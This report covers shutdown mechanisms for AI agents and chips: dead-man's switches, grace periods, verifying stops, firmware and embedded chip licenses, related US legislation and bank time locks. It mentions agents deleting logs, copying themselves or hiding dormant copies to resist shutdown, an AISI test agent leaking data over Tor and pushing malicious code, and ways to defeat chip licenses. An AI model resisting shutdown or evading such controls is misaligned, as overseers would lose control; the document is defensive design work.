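| Cut power to the agent's server | Stops | Stops | Runs on |
| Halt the model's chips | Gets no new instructions from the model | The same | The same |
| End the agent's process | Stops | Runs on unless the switch ends it too | Runs on |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Can't open new connections | Runs on if it has its own credentials | The same |
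| Disconnect both servers | Can't reach the databases or the model | The same | The same |

None of these actions cancels the payment or stops the copy. Gulf News raises the same problem in an opinion article about businesses that let AI agents pay bills, noting that the payment instruction may already be in another system when the agent stops.

The hospital should revoke the agent's and its helpers' permission to pay before cancelling the queued payment, because otherwise they could submit another one. It should then search the queue for the payment from a staff account, and end the three processes last. It has ten minutes to cancel the payment, and the engineers who know about it may be asleep.

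The payment system would work better if it checked the agent's permission again at 9:10, when it sends the money. The payment would then fail without anyone having to find it. The copy needs a similar rule that stops it unless the hospital's desk keeps renewing it. Credentials that lapse without heartbeats, as in Deochake's design, would stop the helpers in the same way.

An agent can also affect systems that its operator doesn't control. On July 28, 2026, security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted a malicious code change to a real public project on GitHub. They stopped all related evaluations, which could prevent further submissions but did not withdraw the one already made.

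### Graceful and immediate stops

An immediate stop ends a program mid-task, while a graceful stop gives it time to finish its current step, save its work and close its connections. On Linux, the operating system used on most servers, an operator can send a program either a request to terminate or a kill signal. The program can handle the request in its own way or ignore it, but it can't ignore the kill signal. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs on many servers, sends the request first and by default forces the program to stop if it is still running after 30 seconds.

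That limit is essential because a program that has hung will never finish its current step. An AI agent's current step can also be almost anything. If the hospital tells the agent to finish what it is doing, the agent might reasonably copy the remaining 40 percent of the records. An agent that had gone wrong could use the time to delete logs or start another copy of itself. The hospital should therefore withdraw the agent's permission to begin new work when the grace period starts, and run the timer that ends the period outside the agent.

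The grace period also delays the stop, which matters more when the timeout is short. A 30-second grace period is negligible after a 90-minute silence, but added to the 41-second limit in Deochake's example, it would extend the time before a full stop to 71 seconds.

Good database design reduces the need for a grace period. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent copies a patient's drugs and allergies in one transaction and stops halfway, the database discards the unfinished part. The doctor then finds no record in the new system, which is inconvenient but much safer than a record without the penicillin allergy.

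### The breakers at Salem

The shutdown mechanism at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey worked much like a dead-man's switch. The power that held the reactor's control rods up ran through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Each breaker had an undervoltage attachment, which needed a constant voltage to keep the breaker closed. The protection system shut the reactor down by removing that voltage.

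On February 22, 1983, during startup at 20 percent power, the water level in the steam generators fell too low and the protection system gave a valid signal to shut down, but neither breaker opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, investigators looked into the reasons for the manual shutdown but missed the breaker failure. Three days later, at 12 percent power, both breakers failed again, and operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down.

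The undervoltage attachments had lost voltage as intended, but their latches had stuck. The manual control worked because it also sent current to a separate coil, called a shunt trip, which forced the breakers open. On paper, the shunt trip was the less safe design because a power cut would not have activated it. A mechanism that stops the system when a signal disappears will still work if a wire breaks, but it can fail if a latch sticks.

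The two breakers had the same design and maintenance, and the second added less protection than it would have if their failures were independent. NRC's model normally uses a failure rate of about 1.5 per thousand demands for a single breaker. If failures were independent, both breakers would fail about twice in a million demands. But the model uses a 19 percent chance that the second breaker fails once the first has, which raises the rate of both failing to 2.8 in 10,000, more than a hundred times as high.

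The events at Salem caused no damage. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* describes them as the first time that a US commercial reactor failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage at 0.23 percent for each event, assuming that operators fail to shut a reactor down by hand one time in ten. The estimate does not account for the reactor's low power, which may have made both events less dangerous.

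NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued on the day of the second failure, reports that single breakers had already stuck twice recently at Salem, and at four other plants. After a failure at one of those plants in December 1973, the manufacturer, Westinghouse, had recommended regular cleaning and light lubrication, at first every six months. Yet according to NRC, Salem classed the breakers as unrelated to safety in its maintenance work orders in January 1983.

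Salem's protection system now also activates the shunt coil automatically. This change would have stopped the reactor on both days, but it does not correct the neglected maintenance. An NRC task force blamed the failure on poor maintenance and management, yet its main remedy was to add a different shutdown system to Westinghouse reactors. At a meeting recorded by NRC, W. Kerr asked how that remedy addressed the cause. A second mechanism is still worth having, because it is unlikely to stick in the same way at the same time as the first. If nobody maintains either one, though, adding the second mainly delays the point at which both fail.

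### Forty seconds over the Gulf

On April 20, 2023, the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship left its expected path. The FAA (2023) wrote to the company that the onboard safety system issued a destruct command but the rocket broke up only "after an unexpected delay". O'Callaghan, writing in Aerospace America, put the delay at about 40 seconds.

The trigger worked and, by SpaceX's account, so did the detonators, but the explosion didn't destroy the rocket quickly enough. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the tanks took far too long to rupture and proposed a longer explosive cord. He thought the thicker air lower down had helped break the rocket apart. When O'Callaghan wrote, there was no full official account, and it was unclear whether the detonators had contributed to the breakup at all.

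A NASA official told O'Callaghan that a human safety officer typically takes three to five seconds to decide to destroy a rocket, whereas an automatic system takes milliseconds. Automation therefore saved a few seconds, but the stop still came 40 seconds late. An AI developer could likewise shorten the wrong delay by perfecting a one-second heartbeat while services continue to accept the agent's credentials for an hour.

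The FAA listed 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the safety system. A full-scale test of that system requires destroying a rocket. A hospital can rehearse most of its shutdowns on a spare server, so it has less excuse for discovering a delay during an emergency.

### Stops that do harm

A rocket accident also shows why operators may hesitate to stop something that is moving. A Chinese Long March 3B that veered off course in 1996 carried a system that could have destroyed it. China decided not to use the system for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site, according to Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer whom O'Callaghan interviewed. The rocket crashed near a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds.

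The opposite error ended the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron in 2017. Controllers lost contact four minutes after launch, and a safety officer terminated the flight. The company later traced the lost data to a programming error in ground equipment. The safety officer had to treat the loss of contact as a danger, just as a dead-man's switch would trigger if a broken router blocked its signal.

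A car at 70 miles an hour covers about 100 feet every second, so cutting power to the computer that steers it is rarely a safe way to stop it. The car needs a simpler backup that can keep it in its lane, slow it down and, if possible, pull off the road. Stopping in a traffic lane is also risky because other cars can hit the stopped one. The two Fords in the NTSB's investigation hit stationary vehicles.

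When an AI system that controls an industrial process shuts down, parts of the process may need to keep running. A nuclear reactor still produces several percent of its full-power heat just after the control rods drop, so the cooling pumps have to stay on. If an AI system adjusts those pumps, its shutdown should hand them to a simpler controller or to an operator. Similarly, hospital staff who rely on an AI system to sort urgent messages need a list of the unsorted messages, and somebody to read them, when it shuts down.

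These are fallback states, reduced ways of operating that a system enters when normal operation ends, and they should lead to the safe state. The hospital could also stop the agent in stages, with riskier actions timing out sooner, just as they would get shorter leases. After 60 minutes without a renewal, the agent would lose permission to delete records or make payments. After 75 minutes it could only read, and after 90 it would stop. If a broken router had blocked the renewals and came back after 70 minutes, the agent would have been unable to delete records or make payments for ten minutes, instead of shutting down.

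Staged reduction has a drawback when the agent itself is the problem, because the first restriction reveals to it that a stop is coming. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them, from cases where an AI system deliberately undermines human control. For accidents, the paper recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that operators can reset quickly. Because a deliberate adversary adapts, the paper calls for planned escalation in those cases, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and, in the extreme case, power supplies.

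A dead-man's switch can't distinguish between these cases. One compromise is to withdraw the most dangerous permissions, including the ability to start programs or contact other machines, all at once in the first stage. Only harmless work is left for the later stages, so the agent can do little in response to the warning.

At the top of Gruetzemacher's scale, stopping the system could do damage comparable to the incident's, since losing power could affect life-support equipment. The paper therefore recommends strengthening food, medicine and power supplies beforehand. It argues that officials are more likely to authorize a drastic shutdown if they know the country can survive it. The same reasoning applies to the hospital, where a manager who can fall back on paper prescriptions has less reason to disable the timer.

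### Checking that it has stopped

At Salem, the manual stop on February 22 hid the failure of the automatic one. In a bulletin, the NRC told plants with these breakers to test the undervoltage attachment separately from the shunt coil, in most cases within 24 hours. If the hospital's switch revokes credentials and ends the process at the same moment, a successful drill shows only that at least one of the two methods worked. To confirm that both work, the hospital has to test each one with the other turned off.

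Silence is the obvious sign that an agent has stopped, but it is weak evidence, because an agent that has lost its network connection is also silent and may still be running. A message confirming that the process has ended is better evidence, but it can be as misleading as the signal that Starship's detonators had fired.

The hospital can instead check whether the shutdown took effect. It can try the agent's old credentials at each database and payment service to see whether each one refuses them. It can also check whether the servers have stopped sending traffic, whether the process manager has started a replacement, and whether any records changed after nine o'clock. It needs confirmation from the second provider about the copy.

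These checks should not depend on anything the agent could alter. The NCSC recommends protecting logs and, where possible, making them impossible to change afterwards. The stop can also come from outside the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform can quarantine an agent from separate hardware.

A check also needs a deadline and a next step if it fails. The switch could try to end the process, wait ten seconds for proof that it has stopped, disconnect the servers if none arrives, and cut their power after another minute. Without such a rule, a failed stop leaves the agent running until somebody reads the error message.

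No check can rule out an unknown copy. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when operators lift the restrictions, so operators have to eliminate the threat first. The hospital can at least keep the old credentials revoked, search the logs for transfers of the agent's files, and finish checking the payments and records before anyone restarts the job.

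## Expiring licenses built into AI chips

If AI chips worked only while they held an unexpired license, a copy of the hospital's agent on stolen chips would stop when the license ran out, even if nobody knew the copy existed. A copy on another company's licensed chips would keep running, because the license covers the chip and not the program.

Researchers call this offline licensing, because the chip checks the license itself without a constant connection. Two January 2024 reports, one by Aarne, Fist and Withers and one by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, proposed it as a way to enforce US export controls on AI chips.

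### The firmware design of 2024

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a chipmaker could add to chips already in use by updating the chips' firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls them.

The regulator writes a small file for each chip. It contains the chip's identity number, a license number and an allowance in clock cycles. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip then follows these steps:

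1. At start-up, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, and looks for a license in its permanent memory.
2. It checks the regulator's signature on the license and compares the identity number with its own. The license number must be higher than any the chip has used before, and the allowance must make sense (it can't be negative, for example).
3. If it has no valid license, it reports an error and does no computing.
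4. If the license is valid, the chip records the license number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter falls as the clock runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

The identity number prevents an owner from using one license on multiple chips, and the license number prevents the owner from reusing it on the same chip. The firmware signature prevents the owner from installing firmware that skips the checks.

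Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use them up in about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days.

### How long the chips keep running

When a regulator stops issuing licenses, a chip can still use what it has. The delay before it stops is

(A + S) / f,

where A is the allowance left on the meter, S is the total allowance in its stored licenses and f is the clock speed. A chip that has just opened one of the example licenses and has three more in storage will run for 27 days. With 50 in storage, it will run for over 11 months.

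To counter stockpiling, Petrie proposes that the regulator require evidence of use before it sends more licenses. The chip signs a report, called an attestation, that shows which licenses it has used, and an owner who is saving them gets no new ones. The regulator should still allow each chip one spare, or the chip would stand idle while it waited for its next license. With one license in use and one spare, the delay is at most 13.6 days of running time.

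In this design, a chip loses the rest of its open license when the power goes off. Petrie treats the loss as a drawback for honest owners, but it also stops anyone from loading a chip with a large allowance and storing it switched off. Unopened license files stay valid indefinitely because the example license has no end date. A regulator could add an end date, but the chip would then need a trustworthy clock.

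A rollback attack would restore an earlier version of the chip's record of used licenses, letting the owner use old ones again. Petrie suggests recording each license by burning a tiny fuse on the chip, which can't be undone. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If it has 100 and each 6.8-day license uses one, the fuses would run out after about 22 months of operation. For them to last five years, each license would have to cover 18 days, so the regulator would have to wait much longer for the chip to stop.

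A chip without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a request containing random data every time it starts up, and work only after the regulator signs it. This takes more communication, but the chip doesn't have to keep a record of old licenses.

Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and that a sturdier version would take six. Nvidia's documentation suggested that its H100 chip already had the necessary protections, though it did not show how much secure memory was free. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes firmware licenses as possible on current chips.

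The firmware design's main advantage is speed, but its security is weaker. If the manufacturer signs and releases a version with a serious flaw, an owner can keep exploiting it by never installing the fix. The design also depends on owners installing the licensing firmware in the first place. Petrie proposes making installation a condition of the warranty or of future purchases, which would persuade a large cloud company but probably not a smuggler. Physical attacks are also possible, although they might be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

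### Ten thousand switches on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the license check from the firmware into the chip's circuits. The design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block is an independent dead-man's switch and doesn't rely on a command to stop, because an owner could shield the chip from such a command.

A block receives permission as follows:

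1. It generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, meaning a number for one use only.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authorizer, the organization that decides which chips may run.
3. The authorizer signs each nonce with a secret key. The signed message is the license.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuit, and checks that the license matches its nonce.
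5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up and falls by one with each operation the block permits. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, which might be adding numbers or routing data. If the blocks stop working, the chip's results are wrong. Because there is no wire carrying a "stop" signal, an attacker can't defeat the switch by cutting one.

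A thief could reuse an old license only if a block happened to generate the same nonce again. Petrie puts the chance at about 10^-25 for each new nonce, assuming 36 trillion earlier licenses. But the assumptions in the footnote, 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licenses per block per day for five years, give only 3.65 trillion. The larger figure would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, a number that appears elsewhere in the paper. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion, because even with the larger figure, if a million chips with 10,000 blocks each generated a new nonce every second for a year, the chance of even one match would be about one in 30 million.

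This calculation depends on the numbers being random. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness in case someone biases one of them. Some blocks could instead build their nonces from an identity number and a counter made of one-way fuses, so they wouldn't need randomness. About 2,000 fuses would be enough for daily licenses over five years.

The blocks would take up little space. The signature-checking circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, and the other parts are small in comparison. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie acknowledges that fitting thousands of blocks into a chip's layout could still complicate the design.

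Unlike the 2024 license, a license for a random nonce doesn't identify the chip. Unless another part of the chip authenticates the request, an owner with 10,000 approved chips could leave 1,000 of them idle and request licenses for 1,000 smuggled ones. The authorizer could limit how many chips the owner runs at once, but would need inspections or attestation to know which chips those are.

### Attacks and defenses

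Petrie designed the blocks mainly to withstand a secret project to unlock at least 10,000 chips, backed by about a billion dollars and considerable hardware expertise. A government that has the chips and doesn't mind being seen to attack them is harder to defend against.

| Threat | Main defense | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a license | A new nonce for each request | The nonces must be unpredictable or never repeat |
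| Using only parts of the chip that no block controls | Several blocks on every path, and an audit of the layout | Auditors need access to the design |
| Causing a brief electrical fault during a check | Separate circuits, random timing and fault detectors | A false detection can stop an approved chip |
| Altering the circuits | Very small features, with security circuits beside essential ones | A government may have better tools |
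| Extracting secrets | No secrets on the chip in the main design | Some of the alternative blocks do store secrets |
| Adding a hidden weakness during manufacture | Auditors take apart and photograph a sample of chips | The sample may not include an altered chip |

The last of these defenses depends heavily on sample size. Examining 30 chips gives a 96 percent chance of finding a change made to one chip in ten, but only a 3 percent chance if the change affects one in a thousand.

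The argument for using so many blocks is that an attacker has to defeat all of them without damaging the chip. If an attacker succeeds with any one block 999 times in 1,000, the chance of succeeding with all 10,000 is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. Petrie says elsewhere that the attacker would have to disable a majority of the blocks. The number of blocks an attacker would actually have to disable would depend on whether software could avoid the parts of the chip that had stopped working.

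The calculation also leaves out common-cause failures, such as a flaw in the blocks' shared design. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use different signature methods, partly because a method may weaken over time, and others would use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer and require a different selection of them each month.

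### One guarded processor

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in which a second processor monitors all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. Both would sit in the same sealed enclosure. If sensors detected someone breaking in, the device would erase its secrets and could permanently disable itself by blowing fuses.

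A flexHEG can enforce more detailed rules than a switch that only turns a chip on or off. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could require a time-limited license for all use or only for particular high-risk actions. They distinguish such licenses from general rules built into the device, which treat every owner alike. An authority that issues licenses can refuse one owner because of something the device cannot observe. It could do so in response to a newly discovered danger, but also because of a political dispute.

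Ansari considers one enclosure easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but points out that it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published a figure for how much the second processor would slow the chip down. The sensors can also trigger prematurely, and a false alarm that blows the fuses destroys a working chip. According to Ansari, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version could work, but expected that strong physical security might take several years and that early versions would have to compromise on it.

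A cheaper approach would be to adapt the performance counters already in chips. Ansari thinks this would suit cooperative companies under domestic regulation but would be the weakest option against an attacker, because engineers designed the counters to find faults and owners can access them through the firmware.

### What the license should limit

Petrie chose clock cycles for the 2024 design because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes giving each chip a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, so that a training run above a certain size would need new approval partway through.

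A regulator can't tell the size of a training run from one chip's budget, because thousands of chips share the work. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second can perform about 6 × 10^20 operations during the 6.8 days of Petrie's example license. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which would take about 17,000 such licenses. The regulator would have to add up the licenses that each owner received and find out which chips were working together.

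| Limit | Suits a regulator who wants to | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| End date | Stop every chip by a known day | Needs a trustworthy clock |
| Clock cycles | Stop chips in continuous use within days | Lasts longer at lower clock speeds or if the owner saves licenses |
| Arithmetic operations | Limit the training of large models | Does little to stop an agent that computes slowly for months |

Each of Petrie's security blocks would count only the operations it controls. A block that adds numbers might use up its allowance long before one that routes data, and its failure would corrupt the chip's results. The authorizer would have to set allowances according to how heavily each kind of block is used, or the chip could stop before the intended limit.

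An expired license could slow a chip instead of stopping it. In the RAND version that Ansari describes, the chip would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance. That might let an honest owner save work in progress. But 10,000 unlicensed chips would still have the computing power of about 100 licensed ones, which is plenty for running a copied agent.

### Failures that stop approved chips

A licensing system has to keep approved owners' chips running for years. If the authorizer loses every copy of its signing key, no chip can get another license. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace that key in existing chips, and they stop permanently once their allowances run out.

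Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. But each backup is another copy that could be stolen, and a thief with the key could issue unlimited licenses. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage, because a thief with one of ten keys could unlock only a tenth of the chips. The manufacturer would have to change the pattern it prints on the chips for each new key.

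Faulty blocks may be a more frequent problem, though a less dramatic one. Each extra block makes unauthorized use harder but is also another part that can stop an approved chip. If each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, about 1 percent of chips will have a failed block within a year. In a data center with 10,000 chips, that is about 100 chips, so a training run that depends on all of them would be interrupted every few days. Petrie argues that chipmakers can control this risk with the methods they already use for other components on a chip. They would have to make the blocks very reliable or let the chip tolerate a few failures, but tolerating failures would make an attacker's work easier.

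Petrie suggests making licenses last for days so that, if a connection is lost, engineers have time to restore it or to send the nonces and licenses by satellite or on a storage device. The drawback is that chips would take longer to stop.

Longer licenses don't help after a power cut, because the allowance returns to zero and the blocks generate new nonces, which the owner's saved licenses won't match. If a storm cuts both the power and the network, the power may return first, but each chip still can't run until it gets a new license from the authorizer. The 2024 firmware design works better in this case because a chip can open a stored license as soon as it restarts. However, the stored license also lets a chip keep running after the regulator has refused to renew.

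In data centers without an outside connection, the owner has to carry the nonces out of the building. At 128 bits each, 1,000 nonces take up 16 kilobytes per chip. Petrie notes that this may raise fears of leaks. An inspector can't easily tell random numbers from encrypted secrets, so the owner would have to trust that the chip is sending only nonces. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips can check licenses entirely offline and receive renewals by physical delivery, which avoids a permanent connection but still requires the owner to trust what the chip sends.

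### One signature or several

Both of Petrie's papers suggest requiring several organizations to sign each license, for example two-thirds of an approved group. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring signatures from all, or a majority, of a set of governments.

The choice of rule affects both kinds of error. As an illustration, suppose there are three possible signers. Each has a 5 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign when a renewal is due, and a 1 percent chance of having lost its key to a thief. If these events are independent, the results are:

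| Signatures required | Approved chips get no license | Thieves can sign licenses |
|---|---|---|
| One signer only | 5% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 3% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| All three | 14% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three signers protects better against theft than relying on one signer, and it stops approved chips less often. Requiring all three protects best against theft but stops approved chips nearly three times as often as relying on one. Real signers may not be independent. Three allied governments could refuse together, and three organizations that bought the same key-storage device could lose their keys to the same flaw.

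The rule also determines who can disable whose chips. A country that fears losing its chips in a dispute will want to renew its own licenses, as in the "any one" row. Its neighbors, if they fear what it may build, will want a veto over those renewals. According to Ansari, the main objection to remote disablement is that many states would not accept a single authority with power over their chips. Researchers have suggested dividing the authority but have not worked out the details. Ansari found no prototype of multiparty approval for training runs and no settled answer to what should happen when one signer doesn't respond.

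Whoever signs the licenses, there would be too many for people to examine each one. Petrie assumes in a footnote that each block needs two licenses a day. At that rate, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 every second. A computer would have to sign them, following a list of approved owners, and people would decide whether to take an owner off the list.

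### What chipmakers and security experts object to

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected the whole idea in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It compares them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US government introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

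Part of this objection doesn't apply to Petrie's designs. Nvidia argues against secret controls that work without the owner's knowledge, whereas a licensing system would be public and the owner would handle every renewal. The embedded blocks also can't receive a "stop" command, so a hacker couldn't fake one. But the concern about a single point of failure is sound. Ten thousand separate blocks provide little redundancy if they all depend on one authorizer, because a hacker who shut it down for longer than the licenses lasted would stop every chip. Shared signing and longer licenses would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

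Nvidia also mentions that its chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where an early shutdown could kill people. A law could exempt chips for such equipment, but they would have to be unsuitable for large AI systems, or buyers would use them to avoid the licenses.

Some evidence supports the objection about lost trust. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), Nvidia published its statement after a Chinese regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. If suspicion alone led to a summons, a real off-switch under American control would give foreign customers a strong reason to buy elsewhere. Petrie made the opposite commercial argument in 2024, that licensing might let chipmakers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. Both arguments could be true of different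 customers, and a buyer's choice would depend on what other chips were available.

Ansari answers the objection that no chip is completely secure by arguing that tampering only needs to be detectable. That standard is enough for the equipment international nuclear inspectors use, and it could be enough for chip licensing if inspectors regularly examined the chips. It would be of little use for chips that smugglers have hidden, which were the original reason for the licensing proposal.

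### What existed by late 2026

No AI chip with a working embedded off-switch had appeared in public by April 2026, when Ansari listed such switches among mechanisms that seem technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The most similar commercial product in Ansari's review is Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor. It shows that chips can enforce licenses in ordinary business, but not that they can do so against a government able to attack the chip in a laboratory.

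Existing AI chips have some of the necessary parts. The H100 checks signatures on its firmware, holds a secret key from the factory and can produce signed reports about itself. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a full licensing mechanism, and that wide deployment would take another four years. If the companies had started at the beginning of 2027, they would finish deployment between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

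*The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that chips made before any such requirement would remain in use for a long time. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, older chips would provide half of the total after ten months and about 4 percent after four years. But the older chips could still run whatever they ran at the start.

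On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips would have to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software sends read-only data from the customer's servers to Nvidia and already covered more than 100,000 chips. On newer models, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. The software doesn't stop chips from running, but a licensing authority would need this kind of information to decide which renewals to refuse.

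### The chip-security bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, was close to becoming law in early December 2026. A House committee had approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, along with two measures that restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

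The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track or check the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad, but it would not require the chips to stop working. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered in June, would accept regular inspections, statements from trusted companies or signals that confirm a chip's location. The department would have a year to issue its final rule, which would not apply to chips in the United States.

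The dispute over the Chip Security Act has often been about kill switches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that the version it examined would require the government to assess additional mechanisms, including ones that slow a chip down or switch it off. In reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argued that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches.

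The June text states only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." This isn't an outright ban on off-switches. The Secretary would also have to study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorized use, and could later require some of them. A court might well read the kill-switch sentence as ruling out off-switches, but a company that wanted certainty would need plainer wording.

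Chipmakers disputed even the tracking requirement. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could of course track its chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account.

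Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. This check would keep a smuggled chip from starting work, but the bill would also have to make licenses expire to stop a chip that was already running.

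## Time locks

A time lock can force a wait before anyone can push back an expiry date, turn off a dead-man's switch or restart a stopped agent, so a hurried or frightened manager can't undo a stop within minutes. Banks have used time locks for about 150 years.

### Bank vaults

By the 1870s, robbers who couldn't break into a safe overnight had begun to kidnap bankers and force them to open it, according to *A brief history of the time lock industry*. Inventors responded with a clock, mounted inside the door, that blocked the bolts until a set hour. Until that hour, even the right combination wouldn't open the safe, so threatening the banker was pointless. In May 1875, a gang in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, took a banker's family hostage. The bank had installed a time lock a few days earlier, and the robbers gave up without harming their captives.

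Bankers at first hesitated to buy time locks because the locks kept out their owners too, according to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*. If the clock stopped, nobody could open the vault in the morning. Manufacturers therefore put two or more clock movements in each lock. Hackaday's *Gaze upon this intricate Victorian era time lock* (2019) describes a Yale model in which the first movement to reach zero released the bolts, regardless of the others.

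Using several movements, any one of which can open the lock, makes lockouts less likely but early opening more likely. Suppose that over a weekend each movement has a 1 percent chance of stopping and a 1 percent chance of reaching zero too soon. With three independent movements, the chance of a lockout falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, while the chance of early opening rises to about 3 percent. Banks could accept that because a thief still needed the combination, whereas a lockout could mean forcing open a large vault, which was extremely expensive.

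The industry history contains no documented lockout involving a properly maintained mechanical time lock with at least two movements. *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York* attributes the rare lockouts of the 1890s to mistakes such as setting a lock with only one working movement. A lock with one failed movement still opens on time, so owners can easily put off the repair. Sargent and Greenleaf's *Two movement time lock Installation Instructions* therefore tell owners not to close the vault door until they have replaced the failed movement. Electronic time locks from the 1970s locked owners out when their batteries failed.

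The Hall Safe and Lock Company sold a cheaper time lock with one clock movement and a secret combination that opened the lock if the movement failed. *Hall and Consolidated Time lock Company, Cincinnati, Ohio* points out that this defeated the lock's purpose, because robbers once again had a reason to threaten whoever knew the combination. Hall's competitors made the same point in their 1883 catalog.

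A shutdown mechanism should probably not copy the banks' rule that any one of three clocks can open the lock. Under that rule, an attacker would only have to falsify the least secure clock. Requiring two of the three to agree would make this harder and would still tolerate one dead clock.

### A waiting period for changes

If the hospital puts a 48-hour lock on the settings of its agent's shutdown mechanism, the lock should cover only changes that let the agent run longer.

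| Request | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent, or bring its expiry date forward | Immediately |
| Push back the expiry date | After 48 hours |
| Lengthen the timeout or turn off the dead-man's switch | After 48 hours |
| Restart the agent after a stop | After a wait that depends on its permissions |
| Shorten any of these waits | After 48 hours |

Without the last rule, a manager could cut the wait to zero and then make any other change at once.

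Because a request waits two days before it takes effect, a manager would have to ask by nine on Saturday to keep the agent running without a break past nine on the second Monday. A thief who steals the manager's password on Sunday night is too late to prevent that shutdown. One who steals it earlier has to leave a request on the list for two days, where somebody may see and cancel it. If nobody reads the list, the wait only delays the thief. If a security officer checks the list once a day and misses one bad request in five, both checks would miss one in 25, assuming the mistakes are independent.

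Managers could also get around the lock by requesting an extension at the start of every job, just in case. The 48 hours would then end long before anyone knew whether the job deserved more time. The hospital could refuse requests made more than three days before the deadline, which would leave managers one day to ask, from nine on Friday to nine on Saturday.

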